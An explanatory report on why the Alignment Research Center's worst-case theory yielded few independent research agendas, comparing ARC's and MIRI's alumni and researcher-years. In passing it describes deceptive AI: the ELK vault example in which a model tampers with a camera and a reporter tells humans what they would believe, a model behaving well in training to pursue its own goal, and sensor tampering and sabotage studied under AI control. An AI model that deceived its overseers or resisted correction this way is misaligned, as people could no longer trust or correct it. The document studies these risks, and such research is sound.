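# Why worst-case alignment theory at the Alignment Research Center produced few independent descendant agendas

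## ARC's worst-case theory and what would count as a descendant of it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Paul Christiano founded it in April 2021, about three months after he left OpenAI, and was at first its only researcher. He wanted to build a small theory team and expected to add experiments on whatever the theory produced. ARC also housed a team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. That team later became the independent organisation METR, and the theorists kept the ARC name. ARC now describes its work as theoretical research on formal mechanistic explanations of neural network behaviour.

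Christiano uses "alignment" fairly narrowly. He told the interviewer Daniel Filan in 2021 that a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its users want. It may still make mistakes. He worries most about what he calls egregious misalignment, in which a system strategically deceives people and resists correction.

### Propose, refute, repeat

Most techniques for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on facts about neural networks that nobody knows for certain: what they learn, how they generalise to new situations, how they change as they grow. Christiano's response, in *My research methodology* (2021), was to look for a training method that would work however those facts turn out. This is worst-case theory. It rejects a proposal if there is any plausible way for it to fail, even an unlikely one. The work goes round a loop:

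1. Take an ordinary way of training a capable AI, with no safety measures, as a benchmark. Propose an algorithm that should match its abilities without the danger.
2. Tell a story in which the algorithm produces an egregiously misaligned model, or costs so much more than the benchmark that nobody would use it.
3. Add detail to the story until it contradicts something known about the world, or until it looks like something that could really happen.
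4. If the story holds up, change the algorithm to deal with it. If no new algorithm comes to mind, look for a reasonable assumption about the world that would rule the story out. Then go back to step 2.

The loop succeeds if it produces a precise algorithm that nobody can break on paper, which engineers should then build and try. Christiano also counted it as a success if the loop produced a set of failure stories so general that together they explain why alignment might be impossible, or what else would have to be true about the world for it to work.

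One of his own examples shows why step 3 matters. He imagined an AI that predicts human behaviour by simulating atoms, so that nothing in its model of the world corresponds to anything a person would recognise. The story turned out to be inconsistent, because a computer cannot run a detailed physical simulation of a world that contains that same computer. But he could not rule out a simpler model built from concepts that are strange to humans, which would lead to the same problem.

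In the comments on the essay, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked how plausible a story has to be. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. He conceded that the whole problem statement is "incredibly imprecise", and compared it with early cryptography. Cryptographers began by telling stories about how an eavesdropper might learn something about a secret, and only gradually arrived at exact definitions of security. Most theoretical computer scientists leave that informal stage quickly or never enter it, and Christiano expected this difference to make it much harder to win them over.

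### A vault, a camera and a reporter

ARC's first long report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), applied this loop to the single problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its visible outputs would mislead a human. The problem is usually called ELK, after the report's initials.

In ARC's example, an AI runs the defences of a vault that holds a diamond. Part of the AI is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI looks for actions whose videos they would rate highly. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people have only the video to go on. Suppose one sequence ends with the diamond gone and the camera showing a picture of it, so the video looks perfect. The predictor must still have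 registered the tampering in some sense, because otherwise it could not have predicted what the hijacked camera would show.

An obvious remedy is to ask the model. Its designers add a second output, a "reporter", and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They can train it only on episodes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and they hope it will still answer honestly in harder ones.

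Two quite different reporters would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's picture of events into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the video and the actions would believe, and reports that. On the training episodes the person is always right, so both reporters give the same answers as the person, and any score based on answers alone is the same for both. If some labels were wrong, the simulator would score better, because it would copy the mistakes. With correct labels, their answers differ only later, when the AI finds a plan that nobody can follow. The translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe, since that is what a person would think.

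To make the story exact, Christiano and his co-authors supposed that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's network might record what lies at each point (x, y, z) in space, while the person's might have one variable for where the diamond is. Translating from the first network to the second is then a definite calculation that searches the points for the diamond and sets the person's variable to match. The simulator instead carries over only the video and the actions, and does the rest of its reasoning in the person's network. Nobody expects a real neural network to work in exactly this way, but one could, and under the worst-case rule that possibility is enough to reject the training method.

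In the next proposal, one person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person who is watching, and then labels the episode truthfully. If the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find, the operator might exploit flaw 9 while the observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates the observer would then give wrong answers in training and be penalised. The counterexample to this proposal is a reporter that checks for all hundred flaws. It reasons as well as anyone could with human concepts, so it does as well in training as the translator, but it still fails when the AI uses some fact about transistors that no human knows. Later proposals gave the people AI assistants, or favoured reporters that were simple or fast. Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to every proposal, although they thought their argument against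 one of them, which checks a reporter's answers for consistency across many situations, was far from conclusive.

ARC was fairly strict about what counts as a counterexample. The model has to understand the question, its answer has to be plainly wrong about something concrete, and it has to "know" this, for instance because it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event that it denies. Borderline cases do not count. A solution has to leave the original model about as fast and accurate as before. The contest rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* illustrate how the group measured progress. A strategy could win $5,000 if it survived every counterexample on a published list, even if a new counterexample would defeat it. It could win $50,000 if defeating it required a new idea.

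Entries did not have to solve ELK, and the problem stayed open. ARC later tried to approach it through explanations of why a model gives the output it does. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* sketches this approach with the same diamond example.

### Why paper looked faster than experiment

Christiano expected the higher, worst-case standard to speed up research, mainly because it is easier to think of one story in which an algorithm fails than to find out how the algorithm behaves in practice. Theorists can also spend most of their time on toy cases, because an algorithm that is supposed to work everywhere has to work there too. *Eliciting latent knowledge* says that ARC could test many training strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement and test one. In 2021, models were also too weak to show some of the problems in experiments, and ARC feared that there might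 be little time between when such experiments became easy and when the answers became urgent.

A fast research loop is worth little unless a worst-case method exists to be found. In *My research methodology* Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that looks as if it works at 25–50%. In the ELK report, at the end of 2021, he gave about even odds that ELK has a worst-case solution, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. He said these figures rested largely on intuition. Egregious misalignment struck him as a strange and extreme way for a system to fail, one that good design should be able to rule out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older organisation that long worked on the mathematical foundations of agency and alignment, objected in the comments on *My research methodology*. He argued that optimising for almost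 anything produces misalignment by default, and that nobody could yet write down even a rough design that avoids it. Christiano compared the problem to a malicious zip file that takes over a computer when someone opens it. In some sense this happens by default, but careful programmers should be able to prevent it, whatever the facts about data compression turn out to be. He granted that this does not make such failures easy to avoid. The exchange did not settle whether a worst-case method exists.

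Christiano never thought theory would be enough. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. Even if ARC found a very good algorithm, he expected the later applied work to outweigh the theory by orders of magnitude. A researcher could therefore accept all the arguments for worst-case theory and still consistently choose to work on something else.

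### Three tests for a descendant

A research agenda is more than a topic. It consists of a stated problem, a method and a reason to expect progress, and together these guide several years of work. An agenda descends from a group if it passes three tests:

- Its founder trained in the group, that is, did research there under someone else's direction, whether as an employee, a student or a visitor.
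- The founder now leads the work outside the group.
- Its problem or its method is traceable to the group.

Someone who spent a year at ARC, moved to a university and started a team there on ELK would pass all three.

A former ARC researcher who takes a job at an AI company would normally fail the second test, because the agenda belongs to the employer. But if they later lead a team working on a problem from ARC, the agenda passes, because "outside" means outside ARC, regardless of who pays.

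People who never worked at ARC fail the first test, however much they borrow from its work. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from EleutherAI, a research group known for its open language models, credits ARC with identifying the problem. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), which deals with AI systems that interfere with the sensors people use to check on them, says in one section that it draws heavily on ARC's theory. As late as August 2026, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* used the contrast between the direct translator and the human simulator to introduce a new training method. These examples show that ARC's problem reached other researchers. But people can learn about a problem by reading a document, so the examples tell us little about whether working at ARC prepares people to start an agenda of their own.

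METR does not count as a descendant either, but for a different reason. It shared a legal entity with ARC, but its founder came from OpenAI to start it, and it did not take its problem, measuring what AI models can do, from ARC's theorists.

The third test is the most open to argument. According to the ELK report, many researchers had pointed to similar problems over the previous ten years, so a resemblance to ELK does not show that an idea came from ARC. Showing that requires more specific evidence, such as an acknowledgement, a shared definition or use of the propose-and-refute method.

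The tests can be applied to Resolution, a large alignment nonprofit that launched in 2026 under the name Sequent. Its interests include heuristic arguments, ARC's weaker substitute for proofs about what a model does, but it is clearly not a descendant of ARC. Its founders came from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment, and the launch announcement doesn't mention any of them spending time at ARC. Resolution is much more plausibly a descendant of those two groups, whose subjects its founders brought with them. Even so, some founders had been leaders there rather than trainees, including Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and Daniel Murfet, head of research at Timaeus.

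ARC itself is a similarly doubtful case. Christiano led it outside OpenAI, and the first algorithm he refutes in *My research methodology* is training on human feedback, a technique he had helped develop at OpenAI. So ARC passes the second test and arguably the third. But he had been running OpenAI's language model alignment team, and by his own account he had been thinking about the problem for some ten years. It seems more natural to say that he continued his own work at a new organization. On a strict reading of the first test, ARC is not a descendant of OpenAI's team, though a looser reading would count it as one. Whichever reading is used must also apply to MIRI, where some people arrived with their own ideas.

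### The question and five possible causes

Few of the theorists who passed through ARC have started agendas that meet these tests, while several researchers who trained at MIRI have. Some of the difference may be due to age, since MIRI was founded in 2000 and has had far longer to produce founders. No study has settled how much of the difference remains after accounting for size and age, or what explains the remainder, but there are five possible causes.

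ARC's research may have depended so heavily on Christiano's judgement that people who left could not easily continue it. It may have published too little for others to learn the method and build on it. It may have hired a narrow range of researchers, better prepared to solve a given problem than to choose one. Its problem statements may have changed too often for anyone to leave with one and spend years on it. And evaluation groups, AI companies and governments may have offered the people most able to found an agenda work that looked more urgent.

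## Where ARC's theorists went

At least nine people have held full-time theory posts at ARC since 2021, including its founder, Paul Christiano. Of the other eight, four still worked there in September 2026, three had left the full-time staff, and it is unclear whether Eric Neyman had left. None of the eight clearly leads a descendant agenda, though George Robinson comes close, and Mark Xu's work since ARC is too poorly documented to judge.

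### From one researcher to five

Christiano began alone at ARC in April 2021. When ARC published *ARC is hiring!* in December 2021, he and Xu were its only research staff, and they hoped to add one or two people early the next year. Author lists don't reliably show who worked there. For example, Ajeya Cotra co-authored the ELK report at the end of 2021, but ARC did not count her as staff.

Neyman, who did his doctorate in theoretical computer science at Columbia, first came to ARC as an intern in 2022. Jacob Hilton, who has a doctorate in set theory and had worked at OpenAI, had joined by mid-2023. *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* then gave a new count of three permanent members (Christiano, Xu and Hilton) and, recently, zero to three temporary ones. When Filan interviewed Xu that July, Xu was working on mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging cases where a model gives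 its usual output for an unusual internal reason.

ARC paused hiring in January 2024 and expected to resume later that year. The best evidence of who worked there afterwards is Gabriel Wu's Harvard undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025). Its acknowledgements thank seven people at ARC for their mentorship: Hilton, Christiano, Xu, Neyman, Robinson, Victor Lecomte and David Matolcsi. The group had probably grown well beyond three, although the thesis does not show how many of the seven were there at the same time.

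In August 2025, ARC's team page listed five full-time researchers: Hilton (also ARC's president), Neyman, Robinson, Lecomte (who had studied computational complexity at Stanford) and Wilson Wu (not Gabriel Wu). Christiano had left to work for the US government. Xu was listed as a "research collaborator", along with the physicist Mike Winer and the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Scott Aaronson.

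The page again listed five names in September 2026, but Neyman and Robinson were no longer among them. Christiano was back, now as executive director, and Winer had become full-time. In December 2025, Winer was still a postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, affiliated with ARC, according to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), an account by a two-week visitor.

### Roughly 24 researcher-years

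ARC's headcount is on record for only a few dates, so any total involves guesswork about the months between. The simplest guess is that the staff grew steadily from each date to the next. That gives:

| Period | Months | Full-time researchers, start to end | Researcher-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 to December 2021 | 8 | 1 to 2 | 12 |
| December 2021 to June 2023 | 18 | 2 to 3 | 45 |
| June 2023 to August 2025 | 26 | 3 to 5 | 104 |
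| August 2025 to September 2026 | 13 | 5 to 5 | 65 |
| Total | 65 | | 226 |

That is just under 19 years of full-time research. If every new person arrived at the end of each period, the total would be about 15.6 years, and if everyone arrived at the start, it would be about 22. If all seven mentors in Gabriel Wu's thesis had worked full-time from June 2023 to August 2025, the total would be about 26.

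Visitors are harder to count. If ARC hosted zero to three at a time from January 2022 to September 2026, they would add up to 14 person-years, with a midpoint of 7. Hiring suggests a lower figure. In 2023 ARC expected to invite about half of its visiting researchers to join full-time, and only eight people other than Christiano are known to have joined, which suggests about sixteen visitors. At ten weeks each, which ARC now gives as the typical stay, they would add only about 3 person-years.

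Visitors add 3 to 7 researcher-years to the staff's 19, for a total of 22 to 26, or about 24. The true figure could plausibly be 20 or 30. It would be as low as about 16 or as high as about 40 only if every uncertain assumption were wrong in the same direction. The total also includes at least two years of Christiano's own time, though nobody at ARC was training him.

### Who left, and what they do now

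The table uses only what people and organisations have published about these careers. "Unknown" means that no public source found for the person gives a next post; the person may still work in the field. As set out earlier, the three tests are whether the person trained at ARC, now leads work outside it, and took the problem or method for that work from ARC.

| Name | Time at ARC | Role | Next post | Three tests |
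|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Xu | On staff by December 2021; outside collaborator by August 2025 | Researcher | Unknown | Passes the first; the others are unknown |
| David Matolcsi | A little over a year, ending before August 2025 | Researcher | European AI Office | Passes the first only |
| George Robinson | Full-time in August 2025; gone by September 2026 | Researcher | Independent researcher, London | Passes the first and third; not yet the second |
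| Eric Neyman | Intern in 2022; full-time in August 2025; not on the September 2026 list | Intern, then researcher | Unknown; may not have left | Passes the first; the others are unknown |
| Paul Christiano | From April 2021, with a period away | Founder | US AI Safety Institute and its successor; now back at ARC | Fails the first |
| Gabriel Wu | Before March 2025 | Visiting researcher | OpenAI, alignment research | Passes the first only |
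| Zihao Chen, Jacob Stavrianos, Jiawei Li, Michael Sklar | Dates unknown | Visitors or collaborators | Unknown | Unknown |

**George Robinson** comes closest to being a founder. He came to ARC from a doctorate in algebraic number theory and worked there as a full-time researcher, so he passes the first test. His profile at MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, describes him as independent and "looking to lead a research effort in London supporting this agenda". That agenda is a systematic, theoretically grounded approach to mechanistic interpretability, and the profiles of ARC's staff describe ARC's work in the same words.

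The projects he offers to fellows are all on ARC's subjects, which leaves little doubt about the third test. Some are about mechanistic estimation, which means using the structure of a calculation to deduce a quantity that people would normally estimate by random sampling. Others involve finding heuristic explanations, short of proof, for why mathematical statements are true. Fellows can also work on the theory of such arguments, including "no-coincidence" principles, which hold roughly that a very surprising mathematical pattern always has a reason.

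He falls short on the second test. He supervises fellows on projects they choose together, which is leadership on a small scale, but as of November 2026 MATS still described the London effort as something he was looking to lead. He is also one of six mentors for ARC's own fellows in MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, so his work is not yet fully separate from ARC's.

If the London group gets going, it should probably count as a descendant. The tests require only that someone outside ARC leads the work, not that the ideas are new. The case would be less clear if the group only worked through a list of problems ARC had drawn up, because it would then be more like a second ARC office. Who decides what to drop when an approach fails would be a good indication of the group's independence. A more generous reader could already count Robinson's mentoring as a descendant agenda. ARC would then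 have one descendant from three known staff departures, which is not obviously a poor record.

**Gabriel Wu** had something close to an agenda before he took his next job. His thesis deals with what he calls deductive estimation, and one of its examples, which he credits to Xu, estimates the number of valid Sudoku grids. There are 9^81 ways to fill 81 cells with digits. A row filled at random contains all nine digits with probability 9!/9^9, or about one in a thousand, and the same goes for each column and each box. Treating all 27 conditions as independent and multiplying gives an absurd estimate of about 0.00003 grids. A better estimate starts from grids whose boxes are already correct and treats only the rows and columns as independent. It gives about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10^21, so the second estimate is still far too low, but it improved on the first by taking account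 of more of the structure, without sampling any grids.

Wu applied this kind of reasoning to neural networks. Working layer by layer, his estimators replace the true distribution of activations with the closest match from a simple family, such as normal distributions. He tried to estimate the probability of language model outputs too rare to show up in ordinary samples. His methods beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for the oversampling. On a small recurrent network trained on a toy task, his methods often gave a better training target than the standard loss.

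The thesis has a problem, a method and reasons to expect progress, and it explicitly draws on ARC's work. If Wu had gone on to lead a group working on it, he would have passed all three tests. He became an alignment researcher at OpenAI instead, so he fails the second. MATS lists ten research interests for him there, from monitoring AI systems to multi-agent safety. They include interpretability but nothing specific to ARC, so on present evidence he also fails the third. However, the list is too broad to show much about his daily work.

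**David Matolcsi** worked at ARC for a little more than a year and later explained in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he had become sceptical of its research. By then he was at the European AI Office, which handles AI policy and regulation for the European Commission. His posts address ARC's problems, but they are a critique rather than a research agenda, and there is no sign that he has begun one of his own.

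The most important gap in the record is whether **Mark Xu** has founded anything. He was ARC's first known hire and a co-author of the ELK report, so he is the person most likely to have learned the propose-and-refute method from Christiano. His forum profile still listed ARC as his workplace in May 2025, and three months later ARC listed him as a collaborator. The claim that ARC's theorists have founded nothing assumes that Xu hasn't either.

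It is unclear whether **Eric Neyman** has left ARC. His website still listed ARC as his employer in July 2026, but ARC's September list omits him. A MATS page lists him as an ARC researcher. That page is probably fairly recent, because it gives Hilton's title as vice president for research, and Hilton was still president in August 2025. Neyman may have left in late summer 2026, or one of these pages may be out of date. If he did leave, he has had only a few months to start anything.

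**Paul Christiano** fails the first test because he founded ARC and brought its first problems with him. While away from ARC, he was technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute and at its replacement, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he has since joined, his work there included evaluating frontier models for dangerous capabilities. That work did not continue ARC's theory, and he has now returned to the theory.

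The visitors are the least complete part of the table. ARC's blog credits Chen, Stavrianos, Li and Sklar in a single sentence that does not distinguish between staff, visitors and collaborators. If ARC has had sixteen or more visitors, most are not in the table. Most of ARC's permanent staff first came as visitors, so the visitors who went elsewhere are largely people who did not get an offer or turned one down. Ten weeks is also a short time to learn a method well enough to build a programme on it. The visitor of December 2025 stayed for only two weeks, worked on small problems suited to a background in statistical physics, and hoped to keep thinking about them afterwards. Aaronson and Lincoln had their own research careers before they collaborated with ARC, so they would fail the first test whatever they did next.

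### Four who stayed

Hilton, Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Winer were still at ARC in September 2026. They don't count as people who failed to found an agenda, because they were still developing the original one and had no occasion to found another.

Some of what they and Neyman did inside ARC would have looked like starting a new agenda if they had done it elsewhere. In 2025 Neyman's *Competing with sampling* set out a new goal for the group, which he called the matching sampling principle: given a suitable explanation of a neural network, an estimate deduced from the network's structure should be at least as accurate as random sampling that takes the same computing time. He hoped such estimates would do far better than sampling on trained networks. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about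 10^18 runs to detect it. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

Neyman's post has everything a research agenda needs: a precise problem, a method, reasons to believe in it, early results and a list of open cases. If he had published it from a university after leaving ARC, it would have been a clear descendant. He was reporting a group's work and might not have developed the agenda alone, but the same is true of many people who leave and start their own.

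Winer gives another example in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, speaking for himself and not for ARC. He thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what an AI should be aligned to, and he hopes to start serious work on it soon. This might become the subject of a new group at a university, but at ARC it is part of an existing plan. Hilton was president of ARC during Christiano's absence, so at least one of its theorists has run a research organisation without having to found one.

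Staying at ARC can also be evidence, depending on the reason. Some people stay because they think ARC's approach is the best available. Others might stay because their work there has not prepared them to choose a direction of their own. A staff list doesn't show which reason applies. Neyman's and Winer's posts are some evidence against the second explanation in their cases. Much less is public about how Lecomte and Wilson Wu see their own direction.

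## What researchers trained at MIRI founded, and how far size and age explain the gap

MIRI is 21 years older than ARC, but it did not focus on research for most of those extra years. According to MIRI's own history, it turned to the alignment problem around 2003, spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities of people concerned about existential risk, and made mathematical research its main focus only in 2013. This research was on agent foundations, the study of how idealised agents reason, decide and pursue goals.

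Logical uncertainty is a good example of the problems MIRI worked on. A computer that hasn't yet calculated some distant digit of π has to guess it, although the answer is already fixed. *2015 in review* (Bourgon 2016) describes two things a sensible guesser should do. If it knows that two claims can't both be true, its probabilities for them should add up to at most 1. Once it has seen enough digits of π, it should expect 3s and 8s equally often, even without a proof. In 2015 MIRI had a separate algorithm for each requirement, but the two seemed incompatible. The following year Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI found a single method, logical induction, that did both.

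### How MIRI trained people

MIRI had three researchers at the start of 2015 and six at the end. It hired Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor, Andrew Critch and Garrabrant, while its director, Nate Soares, moved from research to management. Many more people worked with MIRI without joining its staff. That year it made "research associate", previously a mostly unpaid role, a paid post for people based elsewhere, and seven associates did substantial work. It also took on three interns, held six summer workshops, sponsored a three-week summer fellowship and opened an online research forum, where its researchers and collaborators posted 139 times that year. By 2019 most of MIRI's recruits came from a newer series of four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists, which ran eight times that year.

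One exchange shows how these channels worked together. At a 2015 workshop Garrabrant, who was not yet on the staff, proposed a conjecture about how proof length bears on questions of the form "what if this program had done something else?" Sam Eisenstat, another outsider, posted a counterexample. Someone revised the conjecture, and Eisenstat refuted the new version too. MIRI hired Garrabrant that December and announced in 2017 that Eisenstat was joining from Google. The exchange was much like ARC's loop of proposal and counterexample, except that part of it took place on a public forum.

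MIRI also wanted researchers with their own view of the whole problem. In a 2016 Q&A, someone from MIRI wrote that the ideal researcher has a big-picture account of what aligned AI requires and lets it guide their daily work. In 2019, MIRI described its management as fairly flat and said that its mathematical research mostly followed individual taste. Working this way may have prepared researchers to start their own agendas, but it would also attract people who were going to start one anyway, and we can't separate the two effects using MIRI's record.

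### Three groups outside MIRI

Vanessa Kosoy was a MIRI research associate by 2015, when she was developing her own approach to logical uncertainty. She first set out her learning-theoretic agenda in 2018 and restated it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). She wants a mathematical theory of agents that learn with limited computing power, one that is strong enough to prove that an alignment method works under stated assumptions. One obstacle is that an agent learning by trial and error may discover an irreversible mistake, which she calls a trap, only by making it.

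Agents that have to learn about each other face a different obstacle, which game theorists call the grain of truth problem. Standard guarantees apply only if the learner's hypotheses include the truth, and that is hard to arrange when two equally complicated agents are each trying to model the other. Taylor and Benya Fallenstein worked on this problem at MIRI with the computer scientist Jan Leike, so Kosoy's link to MIRI's research is quite specific.

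Kosoy now leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which consisted of her and Alex Appel when she applied for money to hire a third researcher. The application, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, put the previous year's spending at about $400,000. The funders included MIRI and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In October 2026 the Alignment Journal listed Kosoy on its senior editorial board and Christiano on its advisory board.

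Whether MIRI trained Kosoy is debatable. She describes herself as an associate who receives MIRI funding but is not an employee and does not know its internal workings. It still seems fair to count her, because MIRI gave its own employees a lot of freedom, and counting only closely supervised researchers would exclude most of those employees too.

Evan Hubinger studies learned optimisation, in which training can produce a model that pursues its own goal, which may differ from the one its designers intended. In the most worrying case, the model behaves well during training only because it has worked out that this serves its goal. Hubinger wrote about this with Garrabrant and three others, and in 2018 MIRI mentioned their forthcoming paper as part of its agent foundations work. MIRI hired him the next year. He planned to solve the problem for amplification, Christiano's idea of supervising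 a strong AI with the combined help of many weaker ones, so his agenda also drew on the work of ARC's future founder.

By 2025 Hubinger headed Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic, according to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. The team looks for ways the company's alignment methods could fail. One obvious failure would be a model that only appears to be aligned. He leads this work inside a company, which the second test allows.

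Alex Altair leads Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations. Dovetail's *Contributors* page lists him as a former MIRI fellow without giving dates or describing the role, so he may have been there only briefly. The group grew out of a fellowship he advertised in September 2024, according to *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (Altair, 2025). He had a $60,000 grant and four fellows, who by mid-February had worked about 1,000 hours in total and published two posts with small original results. Altair wrote that he had not produced a result himself in three years of research.

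Dovetail (2025) then won a grant from ARIA, and Altair and Alfred Harwood planned to lead four to six others. One of their suggested projects starts from a theorem that any agent able to achieve every goal in a certain set must contain enough information to reconstruct its whole environment. That set of goals is not very realistic, so the project aims to prove something similar for a better one. Dovetail was recruiting again in 2026, according to the listing *Research Fellowship (2026)*.

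### MIRI gives up its theory team

MIRI (2024) says it first cut back its alignment research in 2021–2022, while it was rethinking its strategy. In January 2024 Bourgon (2024), by then MIRI's chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably come ahead of research. That June MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or letting it become a separately funded group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both.

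The break was not quite complete. An older MIRI staff page, *Our Team*, listed five theorists: Garrabrant, Eisenstat, Fallenstein, Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Eisenstat and Fallenstein were still on MIRI's *Team* page in May 2026.

Demski is blunter than MIRI, writing in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) that MIRI "eliminated" the team. At the time, he had been out of work for over a month and had not yet found funding. He intended to continue what he calls the Tiling Agents programme, which studies when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep its safety-relevant properties and, more broadly, when one intelligence can trust another that it can't predict in detail. The problem clearly comes from MIRI, where Marcello Herreshoff had helped produce a paper on tiling agents years earlier. Demski also felt somewhat burned out by secret research, which he thought was slower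 because it got little feedback, and he wanted to work more openly.

It is unclear what Garrabrant has worked on since he left MIRI. He and Demski each have a research problem from MIRI and no one directing their work, so on a generous reading each has a descendant agenda. But neither had clearly built a group, and they became independent because MIRI closed their team. If the team had stayed open, they would probably be in the same position as Jacob Hilton and Victor Lecomte at ARC.

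### Doubtful cases and near misses

At MIRI, Critch studied programs that play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's source code. In one setup, each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Despite the apparent circularity, two such programs can find these proofs and cooperate without becoming easy to exploit. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem that Critch proved for reasoners with limited resources. Löb's theorem concerns what formal systems can prove about their own proofs. In 2020 he co-wrote a research agenda on existential safety that stressed how many people have a stake in the outcome. A 2023 index of active AI safety agendas, compiled by the researcher Gavin Leech, listed Critch as a contributor to work on the boundaries between agents and their environments. That work is only loosely connected to MIRI, and its one full-time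 researcher was someone else.

Stuart Armstrong, a MIRI research associate in 2015, co-founded Aligned AI, which tries to get AI systems to extend the concepts they learn in training to new situations and to ask for guidance when a situation is ambiguous. Leech estimated that about four full-time people worked on this. Armstrong was based at another institution when he worked with MIRI, so he is a weaker example of a MIRI-trained researcher than Hubinger.

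The strict count below includes only people who lead other researchers on a problem with a clear link to MIRI. The generous count also includes one-person programmes and those with looser links to MIRI.

| Founder | Problem | Time at MIRI | Independent | Latest known state | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanessa Kosoy | Theory of agents that learn | Associate by 2015 | 2018 | Two-person group seeking a third | Strict and generous |
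| Evan Hubinger | Models that learn their own goals | Staff from 2019 | By 2025 | Heads a team at Anthropic | Strict and generous |
| Alex Altair | Mathematical properties of agents | Fellow, dates unknown | 2024 | Co-leads Dovetail | Strict and generous |
| Abram Demski | When agents can trust each other | Associate by 2015, later staff | 2024 | Working alone in August 2024 | Generous |
| Scott Garrabrant | Logical uncertainty and counterfactuals | Staff from December 2015 | 2024 | Unclear | Generous |
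| Andrew Critch | Cooperation and boundaries | Staff from September 2015 | By 2020 | Contributing to work on boundaries in 2023 | Generous |
| Stuart Armstrong | Extending learned concepts | Associate by 2015 | By 2023 | About four people in 2023 | Generous |

A reader could challenge even the strict entries, rejecting Kosoy because she directed her own work, Altair because his role is undocumented, and Hubinger because stress-testing is fairly different from agent foundations. MIRI would then have no strict descendants, and there would be no gap to explain.

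Taylor is in neither count. In 2016 she led a new MIRI agenda on aligning machine learning systems, which took up half the research team, according to MIRI (2016). That agenda was internal to MIRI, as Eric Neyman's matching sampling principle was to ARC, and she is not known to have led a later version elsewhere. Ryan Carey, who joined MIRI as an assistant research fellow in 2016, later worked on causal models of agents' incentives with several others, but apparently did not lead them.

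Buck Shlegeris worked at MIRI in 2019, when he was the contact for its workshops, and went on to lead Redwood Research, which is larger than CORAL or Dovetail. He is also excluded here because Redwood is best known for AI control, which does not come from MIRI's mathematics. AI control is the study of how to get useful work safely out of a model that may be trying to sabotage that work. Redwood also drew on ARC's theory in its work on measurement tampering, even though its leader came from MIRI.

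AI Impacts, Katja Grace's forecasting and strategy project, began with MIRI's support. It does not work on alignment theory, so MIRI's count excludes it, just as ARC's count excludes METR.

MIRI influenced John Wentworth, but there is no sign that it employed or directed him. He studies whether very different minds would learn the same high-level concepts. Kosoy thanked him for reviewing her 2023 agenda, and Dovetail offers its fellows one of his open problems, so his work is close to that of MIRI's alumni.

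On a loose enough definition, ARC itself descends from MIRI. Christiano attended MIRI's first research workshop and wrote a paper with Fallenstein and Taylor on reflective oracles, a tool for reasoning about agents as powerful as oneself. ARC's heuristic arguments are also close to logical uncertainty, since both concern what to believe about a mathematical claim that nobody has proved. Neither count includes ARC, because Christiano came to MIRI as an outside collaborator and began ARC with a problem about training methods.

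### How many descendants should ARC have?

One way to allow for size is to calculate the number of descendants MIRI produced per researcher-year and apply that rate to ARC. The table gives MIRI's researcher-years, estimated in the same way as ARC's.

| Period | Years | Researchers, start to end | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2014 | 2 | 1 to 3 | 4 |
| 2015 | 1 | 3 to 6 | 4.5 |
| 2016 to 2017 | 2 | 6 to 11 | 17 |
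| 2018 | 1 | 11 to 13 | 12 |
| January 2019 to February 2020 | 1.1 | 13 to 20 | 18 |
| February 2020 to June 2024 | 4.4 | 20 to 5 | 55 |
| Total | 11.5 | | 110.5 |

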